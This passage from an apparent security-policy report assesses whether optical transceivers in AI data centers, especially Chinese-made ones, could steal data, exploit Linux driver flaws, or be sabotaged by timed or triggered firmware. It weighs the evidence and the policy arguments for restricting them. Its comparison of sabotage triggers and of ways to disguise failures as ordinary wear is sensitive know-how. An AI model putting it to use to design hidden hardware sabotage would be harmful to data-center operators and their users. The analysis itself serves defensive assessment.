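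Work on implants in optical components is at an earlier stage. In *SerIOS*, Göhring de Magalhães, Nicolescu and Nikdast (2023) studied silicon circuits that guide light, like those in many new modules. They considered an implant that a chip factory adds to divert or distort light signals, for example by heating a nearby part of the circuit. They inserted such attacks into test systems at random, and their monitoring circuit detected all of them. But they worked with simulations and a programmable chip, and modeled optical processors more than network links.

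*Security of Electrical, Optical and Wireless On-Chip Interconnects* (Weerasena and Mishra, 2023) surveys attacks on the links inside a single chip. Chip designers often buy parts of their designs from other companies, and a dishonest supplier could hide an implant in its part, much as a module maker could hide one in a module. No one seems to have published a demonstration, even in a laboratory, of an implant that steals data from inside an 800-gigabit module.

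Implants on ordinary circuit boards can be cheap. *Adding a Hardware Backdoor to a Networked Computer* (Schneier, 2019) describes how the security researcher Monta Elkins added a $2 chip to a Cisco firewall so that a remote attacker could take control of it. In Hackaday's *Building a Proof of Concept Hardware Implant* (2018), an experimenter took over a network card's management bus, which is closely related to the bus that modules use. A module has less control over its own bus because the standard only lets it respond to the host.

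News articles have also claimed that investigators found implants in the network connectors of real servers. The security company NCC Group concluded in *Much ado about hardware implants* that the articles gave too few technical details to reconstruct the attack.

### From the module to the host

Irina Tsukerman, a geopolitical analyst interviewed in *With FCC ban on new Chinese-made optical transceivers for DCs likely* (Schuman, 2026), argues that the fear of malware should be taken seriously because modules have firmware, memory and a management interface. Malicious code could live in a module for these reasons, but it would need a mistake in the host's software to spread. A module can't read or write the host's memory directly, as some expansion cards inside a server can. It can only supply data that the host might mishandle.

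One way for a module to attack its host is to create or alter packets. A module that can do this could attack as any hostile computer on the network could, with the advantage that all traffic on the link passes through it. The module that benjojo tested had a feature for answering on behalf of another machine's address, although benjojo struggled to make it work. Encrypted connections and signed software protect the host fairly well against such attacks, which need the same packet-reading circuits as interception.

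The management interface is a more plausible route, because an attacker would only need to alter the firmware in the module's microcontroller. Host programs that read data from this interface include the operating system's drivers, the network card's firmware and monitoring software such as SONiC's. Much of this data is text, such as the maker's name and the serial number, which may end up in logs and web pages. A module could exploit a program that treated this text as a command or expected less data than it received.

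In an ordinary read, the host sets how many bytes to read. In Google's published copy of the Linux driver for SFP modules, an older and slower type, the default limit is 16 bytes at a time. The longer messages that the host and module exchange during a firmware update are riskier because the module specifies the length of its reply. Linux has supported these messages since version 6.11, and the code that handles them has had at least three serious flaws.

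*CVE-2025-37791*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes a bug made public in May 2025 in code that checked a module's status during an update. The code should have read one byte, but it used the size of a memory address instead, which is eight bytes on a modern server. The extra bytes overwrote nearby memory and crashed a Dell server, with no malicious module involved.

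Two more flaws followed in July 2026, and a module could be built to cause the damage in both. MITRE's *CVE-2026-63996* (2026) describes a flaw in which Linux rejected replies that were too short but accepted ones that were too long. If a module reported a length of 255 bytes, Linux could write up to 135 bytes past the end of a 120-byte space. MITRE's *CVE-2026-63995* (2026) describes one in which the module set how many bytes of the firmware file Linux copied into a 112-byte space. Linux didn't check the number, so up to 143 bytes of the file could overwrite other data.

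A dishonest supplier would be well placed to exploit this last flaw, because it both makes the module that gives the false number and writes the file whose contents end up in the wrong place.

An attacker who exploited either flaw could run code in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and so take control of the server. The module's own limits would then hardly matter, because the server has plenty of storage, a fast network connection and access to data before it is encrypted, possibly including the weights of the model it is running. Control of a switch would also be valuable, since a switch can copy or redirect traffic from many machines.

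But corrupting memory is only the first step toward running code, and Linux has defenses against the later steps. In the 2025 case, Linux detected the damage and halted the server, which is much less serious than an infection. Plugging in a module also isn't enough to trigger these flaws. Someone with network administration rights on the host must start a firmware update, although MITRE notes that ordinary users can sometimes obtain such rights. A supplier could wait for an update or encourage one by publishing new firmware.

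These conditions may explain why experts rate the danger differently. The CVE record scores each of the July flaws 7.8 out of 10, or "high", while Red Hat's *CVE-2026-63996 kernel* (2026) rates the reply-length flaw as medium. Linux versions 6.12.93, 6.18.35, 7.0.12 and 7.1 contain the fixes.

Kicinski (2026) explains in *Merge branch 'ethtool-module-fix-a-handful-of-small-bugs'* that the July flaws and other errors were found during work on a different part of the update code, not by catching an attacker. The description of the reply-length fix calls malicious hardware "a bit theoretical" and gives faulty modules and corrupted reads as further reasons for the change. Still, the code had been in use for well over a year before anyone checked those lengths. Network card firmware and commercial switch software read the same kind of data, and outsiders usually can't inspect their code.

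## Could modules be made to fail or be switched off on command?

A supplier could build modules that fail after delivery. This would be much easier than building modules that steal data, because it would take only a change to the microcontroller's firmware. Switching modules off at a chosen moment is harder because an ordinary module has no network address. An attacker outside the data center would have to break into the operator's systems or hide a signal in the traffic.

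A supplier that sets up sabotage in advance usually can't call it off. A government that wanted to threaten another country would therefore need to be able to disable modules remotely, since a threat only works if the attacker can still hold back. Modules that fail early might be enough for a government that only wanted to slow a rival's AI development.

### What bad firmware could do

Firmware can turn off the laser, keep the module from starting, report false readings, raise the error rate, or make the link drop and return. Most of these faults have happened by accident, and manufacturers have published notices about them.

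Intel's *Product Change Notification 107936* (2007) describes a bug that could make a transceiver's microcontroller shut off the optical transmitter. Engineers found the bug in extended tests, with the module set to update its readings unusually often, and fixed it with new firmware. Intel's *Product Change Notification 105208* (2005) describes a firmware error at power-up that sometimes left a module unable to pass traffic. Intel estimated that this bug affected at most 12.3% of units. It had been shipping the modules for almost a year before it investigated three that were returned. Intel said few customers had complained because turning the power off and on made a module work again.

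Faulty hardware or firmware can raise error rates. Cisco (2024) warned that a defective capacitor in some 400-gigabit coherent modules caused more and more errors until the link failed. Firmware could degrade a link in a similar way by applying poor settings to the laser or the DSP.

Wrong diagnostics make other faults harder to find. *Bug ID 725427*, from the network equipment maker F5, describes a module that reports its transmitting power but never raises an alarm when the power is out of range. An operator can work around this by comparing the readings with the limits, but that would not help if hostile firmware falsified the readings too.

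Flapping, in which a link repeatedly drops and returns, would be good cover for sabotage because it has many innocent causes. *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter. Status and Perspectives* (2026) mentions dust drifting through the path of the light. The switch maker Arista traced one set of cases to electrical noise in the power that its switches supplied to the modules (*Field Notices*).

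The module's maker can also get the blame for a fault in the host. F5's *Bug ID 1586265* (2024) covers 100-gigabit modules from the Chinese company Innolight and the American company Coherent that sometimes failed to connect. The cause was F5's own equipment, which sent data before the modules had finished powering up.

A restart fixes a fault only if the module can work correctly on another try, as in Intel's 2005 case. New firmware can correct a mistake in the stored program if the module still responds to its host. But even firmware changes made without malice can cause faults. Cisco (2020) warned that certain modules might lose their signal if an operator went back to an earlier firmware version.

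Hostile firmware could reject updates or erase the code the module needs to start. The operator would then have to replace the module or send it away for reprogramming. Physical damage, for example to a laser that the firmware has driven too hard, always requires a replacement. If the operator suspects the supplier, new firmware from that supplier would do little to fix the problem.

### What would set it off

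A module that failed immediately would not get through the buyer's tests, so a saboteur needs a trigger that comes later.

The simplest trigger is running time, and two accidental bugs in solid-state drives show how well it can work. The server maker HPE learned from suppliers in November 2019 and February 2020 that some of its drives would fail after exactly 32,768 hours of operation and others after exactly 40,000 hours, or about four and a half years. A common type of counter can only go up to 32,767, which suggests that the first bug was an overflow. Cisco, which sold drives with the 40,000-hour bug, said the firmware checked an index against a limit that was off by one. New firmware prevented the failure, but drives that had already reached the limit were unusable.

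HPE warned that drives put into service together would probably fail almost simultaneously, as TechRadar's *New bug destroys HPE SSDs after 40,000 hours* reported. This is dangerous because backup equipment is often the same age as the equipment it backs up. In July 2022 the technology forum Hacker News lost its main server and then its fallback. The Stack reported that the apparent cause was the 40,000-hour bug, for which a fix had come out two years earlier.

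Some faults of this kind are much milder. According to Google Cloud's *Known issues*, firmware bugs in NVIDIA's B200 GPUs can interrupt work once a machine has been running for more than 65 days. Google recommends resetting the GPUs at least every 60 days. A restart would not help with a counter stored in permanent memory, like the one in the drives.

A module can count the hours it has been powered, so it could be made to fail after a set number of them. This trigger would be reliable and very hard to find by testing, because no buyer tests a module for four years. But the supplier would have little control over the date of failure, because an ordinary module has no battery to keep a clock running while it is unplugged, and the host normally doesn't send it the date. Operators install modules in stages, so the modules would also fail in stages, and the first failures would give the operator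 time to investigate.

The supplier could also use a part that wears out early, which requires no hidden code. Cisco (2021) reported premature failures in a group of 40-gigabit modules that customers could identify by serial number. Deliberate early wear would look much the same, so the supplier could plausibly blame bad quality control. However, parts wear out at different speeds, so the failures would probably be spread over months or years.

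An attacker could choose when to disable a module by sending a trigger pattern in the traffic. But the module would need extra circuits or an altered chip to recognize a particular packet, as it would to steal data. A short pattern would also set off the implant by accident, because random data at 800 gigabits per second contains any given 32-bit sequence about 190 times a second.

The attacker would also have to get the pattern to the modules. A packet passes only through the modules on its route, and the back-end network often has no connection to the internet. Reaching thousands of modules there would probably require a program or person inside the data center. Firmware could respond to a cruder signal, such as an unusual series of interruptions in the incoming light, because the microcontroller already measures that light. But only equipment at the other end of the same fiber could send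 that signal.

The third possible trigger is a tainted firmware update. A supplier could wait until a conflict is near before adding the harmful function, but operators would have to install the update, and they have little reason to update modules that work well. Careful operators also try new firmware on a few modules first, so the harmful function would still need a delay to get through that trial.

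An update is also the method most likely to be discovered, because it leaves a file that investigators can compare with earlier versions. If the maker signed the file, the signature is evidence of where it came from.

### The attack on Viasat's modems

On February 24, 2022, the day Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, an attacker disabled tens of thousands of modems on the KA-SAT satellite network. Viasat, the American company that owned the network, reported in its *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) that the attack affected several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. The attack also disrupted 5,800 wind turbines in Germany, according to The Record's *Viasat confirms report of wiper malware used in Ukraine cyberattack*.

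The attacker got in through a misconfigured remote-access device. Viasat found that the attacker then reached the part of the network used to manage modems and sent legitimate management commands to many of them at once. The commands overwrote essential data in the modems' flash memory. SentinelOne's *AcidRain* analyzed the program responsible, a "wiper" designed to make modems and routers unusable by erasing their memory. Viasat confirmed that the analysis was consistent with its findings.

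iTnews' *Misconfigured VPN behind destructive Viasat attack* reported that a factory update could fully restore the modems. But Viasat and its supplier shipped nearly 30,000 replacements because that was the fastest way to get customers back online.

Nothing in Viasat's account suggests that the attacker needed help from the modems' manufacturer. Similarly, an intruder who controlled the software that manages modules in a large data center could turn off transmitters, or load destructive firmware into modules that accept unsigned files. Either attack would work on American modules as well as Chinese ones, so replacing Chinese modules would do little to prevent it.

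An intruder can reach ordinary modules only through their hosts, whereas the modems were on a network that the attacker could reach from outside, and some solar inverters take commands from their makers over the internet. An intruder who controls the hosts can already stop the network, so attacking the modules as well would mainly make the damage last longer.

### What a lost link does to a training run

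A large training run is unusually sensitive to lost links. The GPUs exchange results at every step, so they all have to wait for the slowest connection. If one GPU drops out, the usual software stops the whole job and restarts it from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) calculates how much training time is lost to failures at Meta. With 100,000 GPUs, something fails about every 18 minutes, and restarting takes up to 10 minutes. That leaves 8 minutes of useful work, or 44% of the time. The paper's solution divides the GPUs into groups of several thousand that can each train the model on different data. After a failure, only the affected group restarts while the others continue. This cut the delay to 3 minutes and raised useful time to 80%.

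The network can also tolerate many failures. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that OpenAI and Microsoft use in their largest training clusters. The design divides each GPU's connection among four or eight parallel networks and spreads the packets over more than a hundred paths. When a path fails, the network card can stop using it within tens of microseconds. In one cluster, links between switches constantly go down and come back up with almost no effect on training, and the operators give repairs a low priority.

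A failure matters more in a module between a switch and a server. During a training run on 50,000 GPUs, a transceiver in one switch malfunctioned and its four links dropped repeatedly. Three of those links led to servers in the run. The whole job slowed by about 25% for a minute, then returned to full speed.

If the module in a GPU's network card flaps, however, all of that card's parallel links drop together. Araujo and colleagues write that the job cannot keep running when this happens, although such failures are rare. Reliability therefore matters most to an operator in the network-card modules, which make up 29% of the modules in Corning's reference design.

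A degraded link can do more damage than a failed one if nobody notices it. *MCCL* (2026) cites measurements in which slowdowns from network congestion lasted 72 minutes on average, while some hardware faults lasted much longer. Failed links can also slow communication while the network adapts to them. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026) simulated a cluster of 256,000 nodes in which links to individual nodes failed. Communication took 53% longer when the network took 100 milliseconds to adapt, and 260% longer when it took 300 milliseconds.

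Large operators have good tools for finding such faults. Meta's software identified the right server in 97.8% of about 1,500 failures that engineers deliberately caused to make training jobs hang. Araujo and colleagues describe clusters that test every link each millisecond by sending packets across it. This test is a useful defense against a module that reports false readings, because it doesn't depend on them.

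Services that answer users are usually less fragile than training. Each request needs only a small part of the data center, so an operator can send new requests to servers that still work.

### How often modules fail anyway

Small-scale sabotage would be hard to distinguish from ordinary failures, which are common in large clusters. *SHIFT* (2025) notes that optical transceivers fail more often than copper cables and collects figures from Alibaba and Microsoft Azure, while *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reproduces a breakdown from ByteDance. For Meta's Llama 3 model, *An Information-Geometric Framework for OCS-Reconfigurable Interconnect Topology in Large-Scale AI Clusters* (2026) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, 35 of them network failures. Salpekar and colleagues give the figure for a more recent Meta run.

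| Operator | What the figure covers | Share of failures or interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3, up to 16,384 GPUs | Switches and cables | 8.4% |
| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs | Switches and cables | 5.3% |
| Alibaba | Optics only | 6.7% |
| Azure, InfiniBand clusters | Whole network | 8.3% |
| ByteDance, more than 10,000 GPUs | Active optical cables only | 0.9% |

An active optical cable is a fiber with a transceiver permanently attached at each end, so ByteDance's figure may leave out separate modules. Meta's categories combine optics with other equipment. Optics probably cause between 1% and 7% of interruptions, far fewer than GPUs and their memory do.

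These shares don't measure how often an individual module fails. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites Alibaba's published figure that 0.057% of the links between network cards and switches fail each month, or about 0.7% a year. Each optical link has two modules, so the rate per module would be about 0.35% a year even if modules caused every failure. An assumed rate of 1% a year is therefore cautious but not unreasonable.

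Some estimates of the failure rate are much higher. *MCCL* repeats a calculation that assumes each link lasts five years on average, so that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has its first failure in less than half an hour. At Alibaba's rate, the first failure would come after about 13 hours. Part of the gap may be because the higher estimate counts brief interruptions as well as lasting failures.

### Many failures at once

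At a failure rate of 1% a year, a cluster with 18,500 modules loses 185 a year, or about one every two days, which staff can easily handle. If 5% of the modules failed at once, the operator would lose 925, as many as in five ordinary years. A cluster with 18,432 GPUs probably has far more than 18,500 modules, so the table also gives the numbers for Corning's design. The repair times assume that ten technicians work without a break and take ten minutes per module.

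| | 18,500 modules | 64,512 modules |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary failures at 1% a year | 185 | 645 |
| 5% failing together | 925 | 3,226 |
| Time to replace that 5% | 15 hours | 54 hours |

The 5% figure is only an example. A timer in every module from a large supplier could affect a much higher share, although buying from several suppliers would limit that share.

Redundancy works best when failures are independent. In Corning's design, each GPU's link to its first switch depends on two modules. If 5% of all modules failed at random, nearly 10% of the GPUs would lose that link, and about a third of the four-GPU servers would contain at least one of those GPUs. Meta's method of restarting only the affected group would help little, because every group of several thousand GPUs would have lost some. Meta also keeps spare GPUs, but too few to replace this many.

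A cluster in this condition would be badly damaged but probably still usable. The operator could train at a lower speed on the servers that work, and could move good modules from less important links to more important ones where the types match.

Spare modules might run out quickly in such an attack. If an operator with 18,500 modules keeps enough spares for six months of ordinary failures, it has about 93, a tenth of what it would need. Whether spares of the same model would help depends on the trigger. If the modules failed after a certain number of hours, an unused spare would start from zero and could work for years. If they failed because of a pattern in the traffic, the spares could fail as soon as the attacker sent it again.

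Replacing the modules by hand would take days, but buying new ones could take much longer. Brian Levine, a consultant quoted by Schuman, said that Coherent, Lumentum and other non-Chinese suppliers could not yet make enough modules to replace the Chinese ones if those were banned. They would have the same difficulty after sabotage, especially if several data centers needed replacements at once. A Chinese supplier might refuse to ship more modules during a conflict, and the operator would have good reason not to install any that did arrive.

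*VCSEL-based CPO* cites results from Meta in which links with optics built into the switch ran about five times as long between failures as links with plug-in modules. But technicians can't simply pull out failed built-in optics and plug in new ones, so if a hidden fault disabled many of them at once, the operator might have to replace whole switches.

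## Who could tamper with a module, and is there evidence that anyone has?

The company that assembles a module has the best opportunity to tamper with it, because it writes most of the firmware and handles the finished product. Chip makers, resellers, couriers and the people who install updates also have opportunities, and some of them work for American companies. Neither side in the dispute over Chinese modules seems to have cited a public case of tampering. The argument for restricting these modules is therefore based on what their suppliers could do, and what the Chinese government could make them do.

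### From the chip to the rack

The DSP is the hardest part for a Chinese module maker to alter, because Marvell or Broadcom usually designs it. An engineer at one of those companies could add a hidden function, and so could the factory that produces the chip. In July 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which authorizes communications equipment for sale, issued an order on components from companies it considers dangerous. The order, *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain*, cites research on malicious circuits that a factory could hide in a chip. The DSP's designer could find such a circuit by comparing finished chips with the original design, but this is slow and usually destroys the chips. Competing module makers buy the same DSPs, so a hidden circuit would end up in American modules as well as Chinese ones.

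Changing the microcontroller's firmware takes far fewer people. One engineer at the module maker could add a timer in a few lines of code. Colleagues who review the code might notice, unless the company had ordered the change. Customers normally receive only the compiled program, which is much harder to check than the source code.

At the factory, someone could fit a different part or load unapproved firmware. The maker's own test staff might catch the firmware if they compare it with the approved version. Cignal AI reports that Innolight and other Chinese suppliers are rapidly adding capacity in Thailand and Indonesia, and that Innolight uses a new brand, TeraHop, for its business outside China. A worker in Thailand may be less exposed to pressure from Beijing than one in Suzhou, but moving the factory does little to prevent firmware tampering, the easiest kind, if the parent company still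 writes the firmware.

The company named on a module's label may not have made it, and a customer who trusts the label may never ask who wrote the firmware. Fusion Worldwide, an electronics distributor, writes that NVIDIA does not manufacture its own optics and that Innolight and Eoptolink supply about 60% of its 800-gigabit modules. Cignal AI asks how a ban would treat an Innolight module relabeled by Cisco, or a TeraHop module assembled in Malaysia with a Marvell DSP and Lumentum optics. Relabeling can add some security if the brand owner tests the modules and demands to see the firmware. But it also gives one more company a chance to change the modules, because the maker's name stored in a module's memory has to match the new label.

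The risk of tampering between the factory and the data center depends on how the buyer purchases modules. Large cloud companies can buy directly from the makers. Smaller operators often depend on distributors, the analyst Irina Tsukerman told Schuman, so more companies handle their modules. An attacker who intercepts a shipment can target a specific buyer without the maker's help. The best-documented program of this kind is American. Documents that Edward Snowden took from the NSA, which journalists published in 2014, describe staff opening parcels of network equipment, installing implants and sending the parcels on.

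An attacker could also supply counterfeit modules, which wouldn't require having anyone inside a real manufacturer. A module's identity is usually just text, so a counterfeiter can copy a trusted brand's name and part number. Most counterfeiters presumably want money, and the most likely result is a badly made module that fails early. A buyer might catch a counterfeit by noticing two modules with the same serial number, or by asking the brand owner whether it ever shipped that number. Neither check works well if the counterfeiter copies serial numbers from genuine modules in use elsewhere.

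The last opportunity comes with a firmware update. An employee of the maker or an intruder in its computers could add an implant to the file, and an administrator at the data center could load a different file. Signed firmware would stop the administrator but not the maker. Customers of the same supplier could expose an update aimed at only one of them by comparing the files they receive.

### What Chinese law can require

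Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, in accordance with the law, and to keep its secrets. Americans who want restrictions on Chinese equipment often cite it. In a public comment, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), a Washington think tank, argues that this law, the National Security Law of 2015 and the Data Security Law of 2021 give the Communist Party access to information that Chinese firms collect, even when those firms operate abroad. In a second comment, FDD (2025) says the party can also steer private companies without these laws, by taking "golden shares" (small stakes with special rights) and by placing its officials in important jobs.

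Nazak Nikakhtar, a trade lawyer and former US Commerce Department official, makes the strongest claims about what China requires of companies. Nikakhtar told a congressional commission that companies must hand over sensitive data and technical information whenever the Chinese Communist Party asks, and that Chinese law forbids all companies in China to comply with other jurisdictions' laws (*Nazak Nikakhtar Testimony*, 2024). The second claim is too broad, because Chinese exporters routinely comply with foreign law, for example when they apply for FCC authorization.

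Scholars disagree about whether the law can also require a company to build an implant, rather than just hand over information. The Chinese law firm Zhong Lun concluded in an opinion for Huawei that the government had no legal power to make the company install backdoors. Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, replied in 2019 that the wording mattered little, since a company could not realistically refuse if the government insisted. Jeremy Daum of Yale's Paul Tsai China Center has argued that people read too much into Article 7, which is a general statement of duty. But he doesn't find this very reassuring, because the authorities can apply pressure with or without a statute.

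Clarke seems right to me about the government's power, but the point cannot show how often the government uses that power or what it asks for.

China's rules on software flaws may matter more for modules. Since September 2021, makers of network products have had to report security flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about them. The rules also forbid anyone from giving details of an unpublished flaw to foreign organizations other than the product's maker. The stated purpose is to get flaws fixed, but critics argue that Chinese intelligence agencies can use the reports to attack systems before a fix is ready. A module with firmware probably counts as a network product, so the ministry could learn of a flaw in an Innolight module before Innolight's American customers do.

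An intelligence agency might therefore need only the firmware's source code, the key that signs it and a customer list from the supplier, and could then write the malicious version itself. Very few people at the supplier would have to know. The agency would still have to get that version onto the operator's modules.

Chinese intelligence agencies work with private companies. The Australian Cyber Security Centre names several that supply cyber products and services to military units and the Ministry of State Security, and links them to thefts of data from telecom companies. But these state contractors have much less to lose than an exporter whose foreign customers could leave.

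### What a supplier would lose

According to the Foundation for American Innovation, Innolight earned 87% of its 2024 revenue outside China and Eoptolink 78%, mostly from North America. Cignal AI estimates that Innolight earned over $1.5 billion from the big US cloud companies in the first quarter of 2026. If an implant were proven in even one module, the supplier would probably lose these customers.

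Investors reacted strongly even to the possibility of a ban. *Chinese optical suppliers confront FCC threat after US$19.1B sell-off* (Levi Li, 2026) describes Chinese suppliers trying to calm shareholders in the days after the first reports, which contained no accusation that any particular module was malicious.

The prospect of losing sales is a good reason to doubt that a supplier would tamper with modules on its own initiative, but a weaker reason to doubt that a government would order it to. The government may value other things more than the company's sales, especially in a war. The supplier would also lose those sales only if it were caught, which is unlikely if the sabotage looks like ordinary wear. The prospect may not deter a rogue employee either, because the employee doesn't bear the company's losses.

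### The public evidence

Fusion Worldwide, a distributor with an interest in selling modules, writes that there is no publicly known, confirmed case of a Chinese transceiver supplier gaining access to customers' data. Its statement doesn't cover sabotage. Advocates of restrictions have a strong motive to publicize a case, but they don't cite one either. Schuman, who interviewed several consultants, calls the concern valid but hypothetical for now.

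The lack of a publicly known case is stronger evidence against some kinds of tampering than others. Widespread data theft would need extra circuits in many modules, and customers would have had years to find them. Tampering set to trigger at a later date would not have left anything to find yet. Governments may have secret evidence, but outsiders cannot assess it.

The nearest public case involves larger equipment called optical line terminals, which broadband companies use to connect up to 1,024 customers each over fiber. *Multiple vulnerabilities found in CDATA OLTs* (Kim, 2020), published in July 2020, described undocumented accounts in terminals from C-Data, a company in Shenzhen. Pierre Kim and a fellow researcher, Alexandre Torres, tested two models in a laboratory. They found that the accounts gave full administrator control, which an intruder could use to replace the device's settings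 and firmware. They also found a login service that was reachable from both the internet side and the customers' side.

The researchers then examined the firmware of other models without running it and concluded that those models had the same problems. SecurityWeek's *Backdoors Identified in Tens of C-Data Fiber Broadband Devices* counts 29 affected models. C-Data's equipment was sold under several brand names, so some owners may not have known that the warning applied to them.

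Kim and Torres published their findings without waiting for a fix because, they wrote, "we believe some backdoors are intentionally placed by the vendor". They gave no evidence of who had created the backdoor accounts or why, and nobody showed that C-Data meant them for spying. The accounts were real and dangerous, but engineers sometimes create such accounts for testing or customer support and forget to remove them. The same devices also had many careless mistakes, such as storing passwords in readable form. SecurityBrief Asia (2020) reported that C-Data had made no public statement by July 13.

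A similar case involved V-SOL, another maker of these terminals. Bitdefender describes a built-in login with limited rights, which an intruder could easily raise to full control. The researchers again believed that the maker had put it there on purpose, but this was only their inference.

These cases show that Chinese optical equipment can ship with serious hidden access, whatever the motive, and that outsiders can find it when they can get the firmware. They are weaker evidence about data center modules. Unlike a line terminal, an ordinary module has no network address of its own and doesn't accept logins. Module firmware is also harder for independent researchers to obtain, so they have probably examined much less of it.

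### What the Pentagon's list means

Innolight is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, known as the 1260H list after a section of a US defense law passed in 2021. A company can be listed if the Chinese military owns or controls it, or if it contributes to "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces. The second category is broad and can include companies that have research partnerships with China's industry ministry, or that knowingly receive state help through certain military planning programs.

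By law, the Pentagon lists companies based on their ties and activities. It doesn't have to inspect a product or show that it is unsafe, so Innolight's listing is not a finding that anyone tampered with its modules. The listing might still matter to a buyer, since a company with military ties may find it harder to refuse a request from the state.

At least some of the list's supporters also see an economic purpose in it. Four months before Innolight was listed, Nate Picarsic and Emily de La Bruyère argued in *Electro-Industrial Stack Vulnerabilities* (Real Clear Defense, 2026) that both Innolight and Eoptolink should be. They wrote that a listing would push American companies to create a market for "trusted alternatives". Both are fellows at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies and founders of Horizon Advisory, a consulting firm.

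Picarsic and de La Bruyère also wrote that Chinese makers could put "kill switches" in the firmware of every module, or use modules to introduce malicious code into AI training systems. Makers do control their modules' firmware. But they don't explain in the article how a command would reach the kill switches or how malicious code would get out of a module, and they cite no case of either.

### The case for treating modules as dangerous

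The most detailed official argument is in the FCC's July order, which covers digital components in general, but only those from companies on the agency's Covered List of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk. The FCC reasons that a component's maker could hide malicious functions in it, that antivirus programs and firewalls are generally not designed to find them, and that these functions could remain for as long as the device is in use. This reasoning applies well to a module with a hidden timer.

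It fits other attacks less well. The FCC itself writes that the danger depends on a component's "function, privileges, and integration into the device", and an ordinary module has few privileges. The technical works it cites cover malicious chips, flaws in phone modems and malware in the startup code of computers, but none is about an optical module. The FCC also defers to Team Telecom, a group of US agencies that reviews foreign involvement in telecommunications, but the comment it relies on was made in 2023, in a different proceeding.

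One of the FCC's examples doesn't support its point. The agency cites the program that erased Viasat's modems in 2022 to show what compromised logic in hardware can do, but the attacker sent commands over Viasat's management network and didn't need to tamper with the modems before delivery.

Chris McGuire, a former White House national security official, urged the FCC to cover firmware and software as well, and named optical transceivers among the components to restrict. McGuire argues that a Huawei chip inside another company's device is as dangerous as a Huawei device, because such chips run their own firmware beneath the operating system, in "the most privileged layer of the system". That reasonably describes some chips, such as those that start up a server, but not a module's microcontroller, which cannot read the host's memory.

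McGuire argues more convincingly that a single actor anywhere in the design or production of a chip can introduce a defect. But this is equally true of chips and modules from American companies, many of which rely on factories abroad.

David Feith and Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, make the argument about data centers most directly. They told the FCC that components such as transceivers can be hidden inside larger systems, so that users don't know where they came from, and that the risks are "particularly pronounced with data centers". The trade in relabeled modules supports their claim that users may not know a component's origin. They also warn of "remote access, data collection, and exploitation", though remote access is the weakest part of that warning for ordinary modules.

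Feith and Sobolik are close to the officials they are trying to persuade. At a Hudson Institute event on the FCC's supply-chain work, Feith interviewed the director of the agency's national security council, and Sobolik led a panel that included another FCC official. This is not improper, but it means the FCC's agreement with them is not independent confirmation of their claims.

Some supporters offer little technical argument. Divyansh Kaushik of the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies told Reuters, in a remark repeated by Tom's Hardware, that transceivers "definitely pose a risk" and that the supply chain should be secure from the start. Choosing suppliers carefully before building a data center is cheaper than replacing modules afterwards, but that doesn't show how large the risk is.

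### The case against

Besides the lack of an outside management connection, Cignal AI gives two reasons for denying any real risk. First, the host manages the module, and the host is not Chinese. This limits what a module can do, but the flaws that engineers found in Linux in 2026 show that the host can mishandle what a module sends. Second, the big cloud companies in many cases require MACsec, a standard for encrypting network links. Encryption protects the data on those links, but it doesn't prevent a laser from shutting off. Cignal AI sells market research about the optical industry, and its post is mainly about sales and supply, for which it has much stronger evidence.

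An anonymous newsletter by an investor in chip companies, Irrational Analysis, in *[Market Memo] Orange Man Attempted Chinese Transceiver Ban*, adds that a malicious module would have to defeat the management standard's system of signed keys. But that system is optional, and a dishonest maker's modules would carry genuine keys.

Industry groups focused on the FCC's broad definition of a dangerous component. CTIA, which represents wireless companies, called the definition too vague and wanted to limit the rules to parts that can redirect traffic or see users' data. The FCC answered that a component can disrupt communications without doing either. The FCC has the better argument here, since sabotage is the easiest attack for a module maker. CTIA's members would bear some of the cost of the rules. Hikvision, a Chinese camera maker that is itself on the Covered List, argued that tracing every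 component would be unworkable.

The Chinese response is mostly about American motives. *U.S. Targets Chinese Optical Transceivers at Its Own Risk* (2026), in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the American claims familiar "national security" rhetoric and says they offer no evidence of a threat. The article is right about the evidence, as far as the public record shows. But it is mostly about market shares and construction delays, and never discusses what a module's firmware could do.

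Aman Mahapatra, a technology consultant whom Schuman interviewed, makes a narrower argument that holds up better. He calls a transceiver "a comparatively dumb device" and the near-term espionage risk from the Chinese modules now on sale "thin". He thinks companies that divert money from protecting their software and user accounts to address that risk are responding to headlines. This is probably good advice about spying, but Tsukerman's worries in the same article are broader. They include false diagnostic readings, tainted updates and a supplier that delays replacements during a political crisis, none of which requires a module to read the data passing through it.

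## How do transceivers compare with Huawei equipment, port cranes and solar inverters?

Ordinary transceivers are harder to access remotely than Huawei's telecom equipment, Chinese port cranes or solar inverters. Makers of the other three can often connect to their products after the sale, while transceiver makers normally cannot. Most official warnings about the other three concern this remote access. But Chinese companies are among the largest suppliers in all four markets, and independent inspectors have published much less about transceivers than about Huawei's equipment.

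### Huawei's telecom equipment

Huawei makes most of what a phone company needs to run a network, including base stations that exchange radio signals with phones, routers that forward packets, and core systems that identify customers and connect their calls. Phone companies manage this equipment over a network, so each unit has an address and accepts commands. They may also let Huawei's engineers connect to it to repair faults or install updates. An intruder who controlled a core system could read unencrypted traffic, track phones or cut off service.

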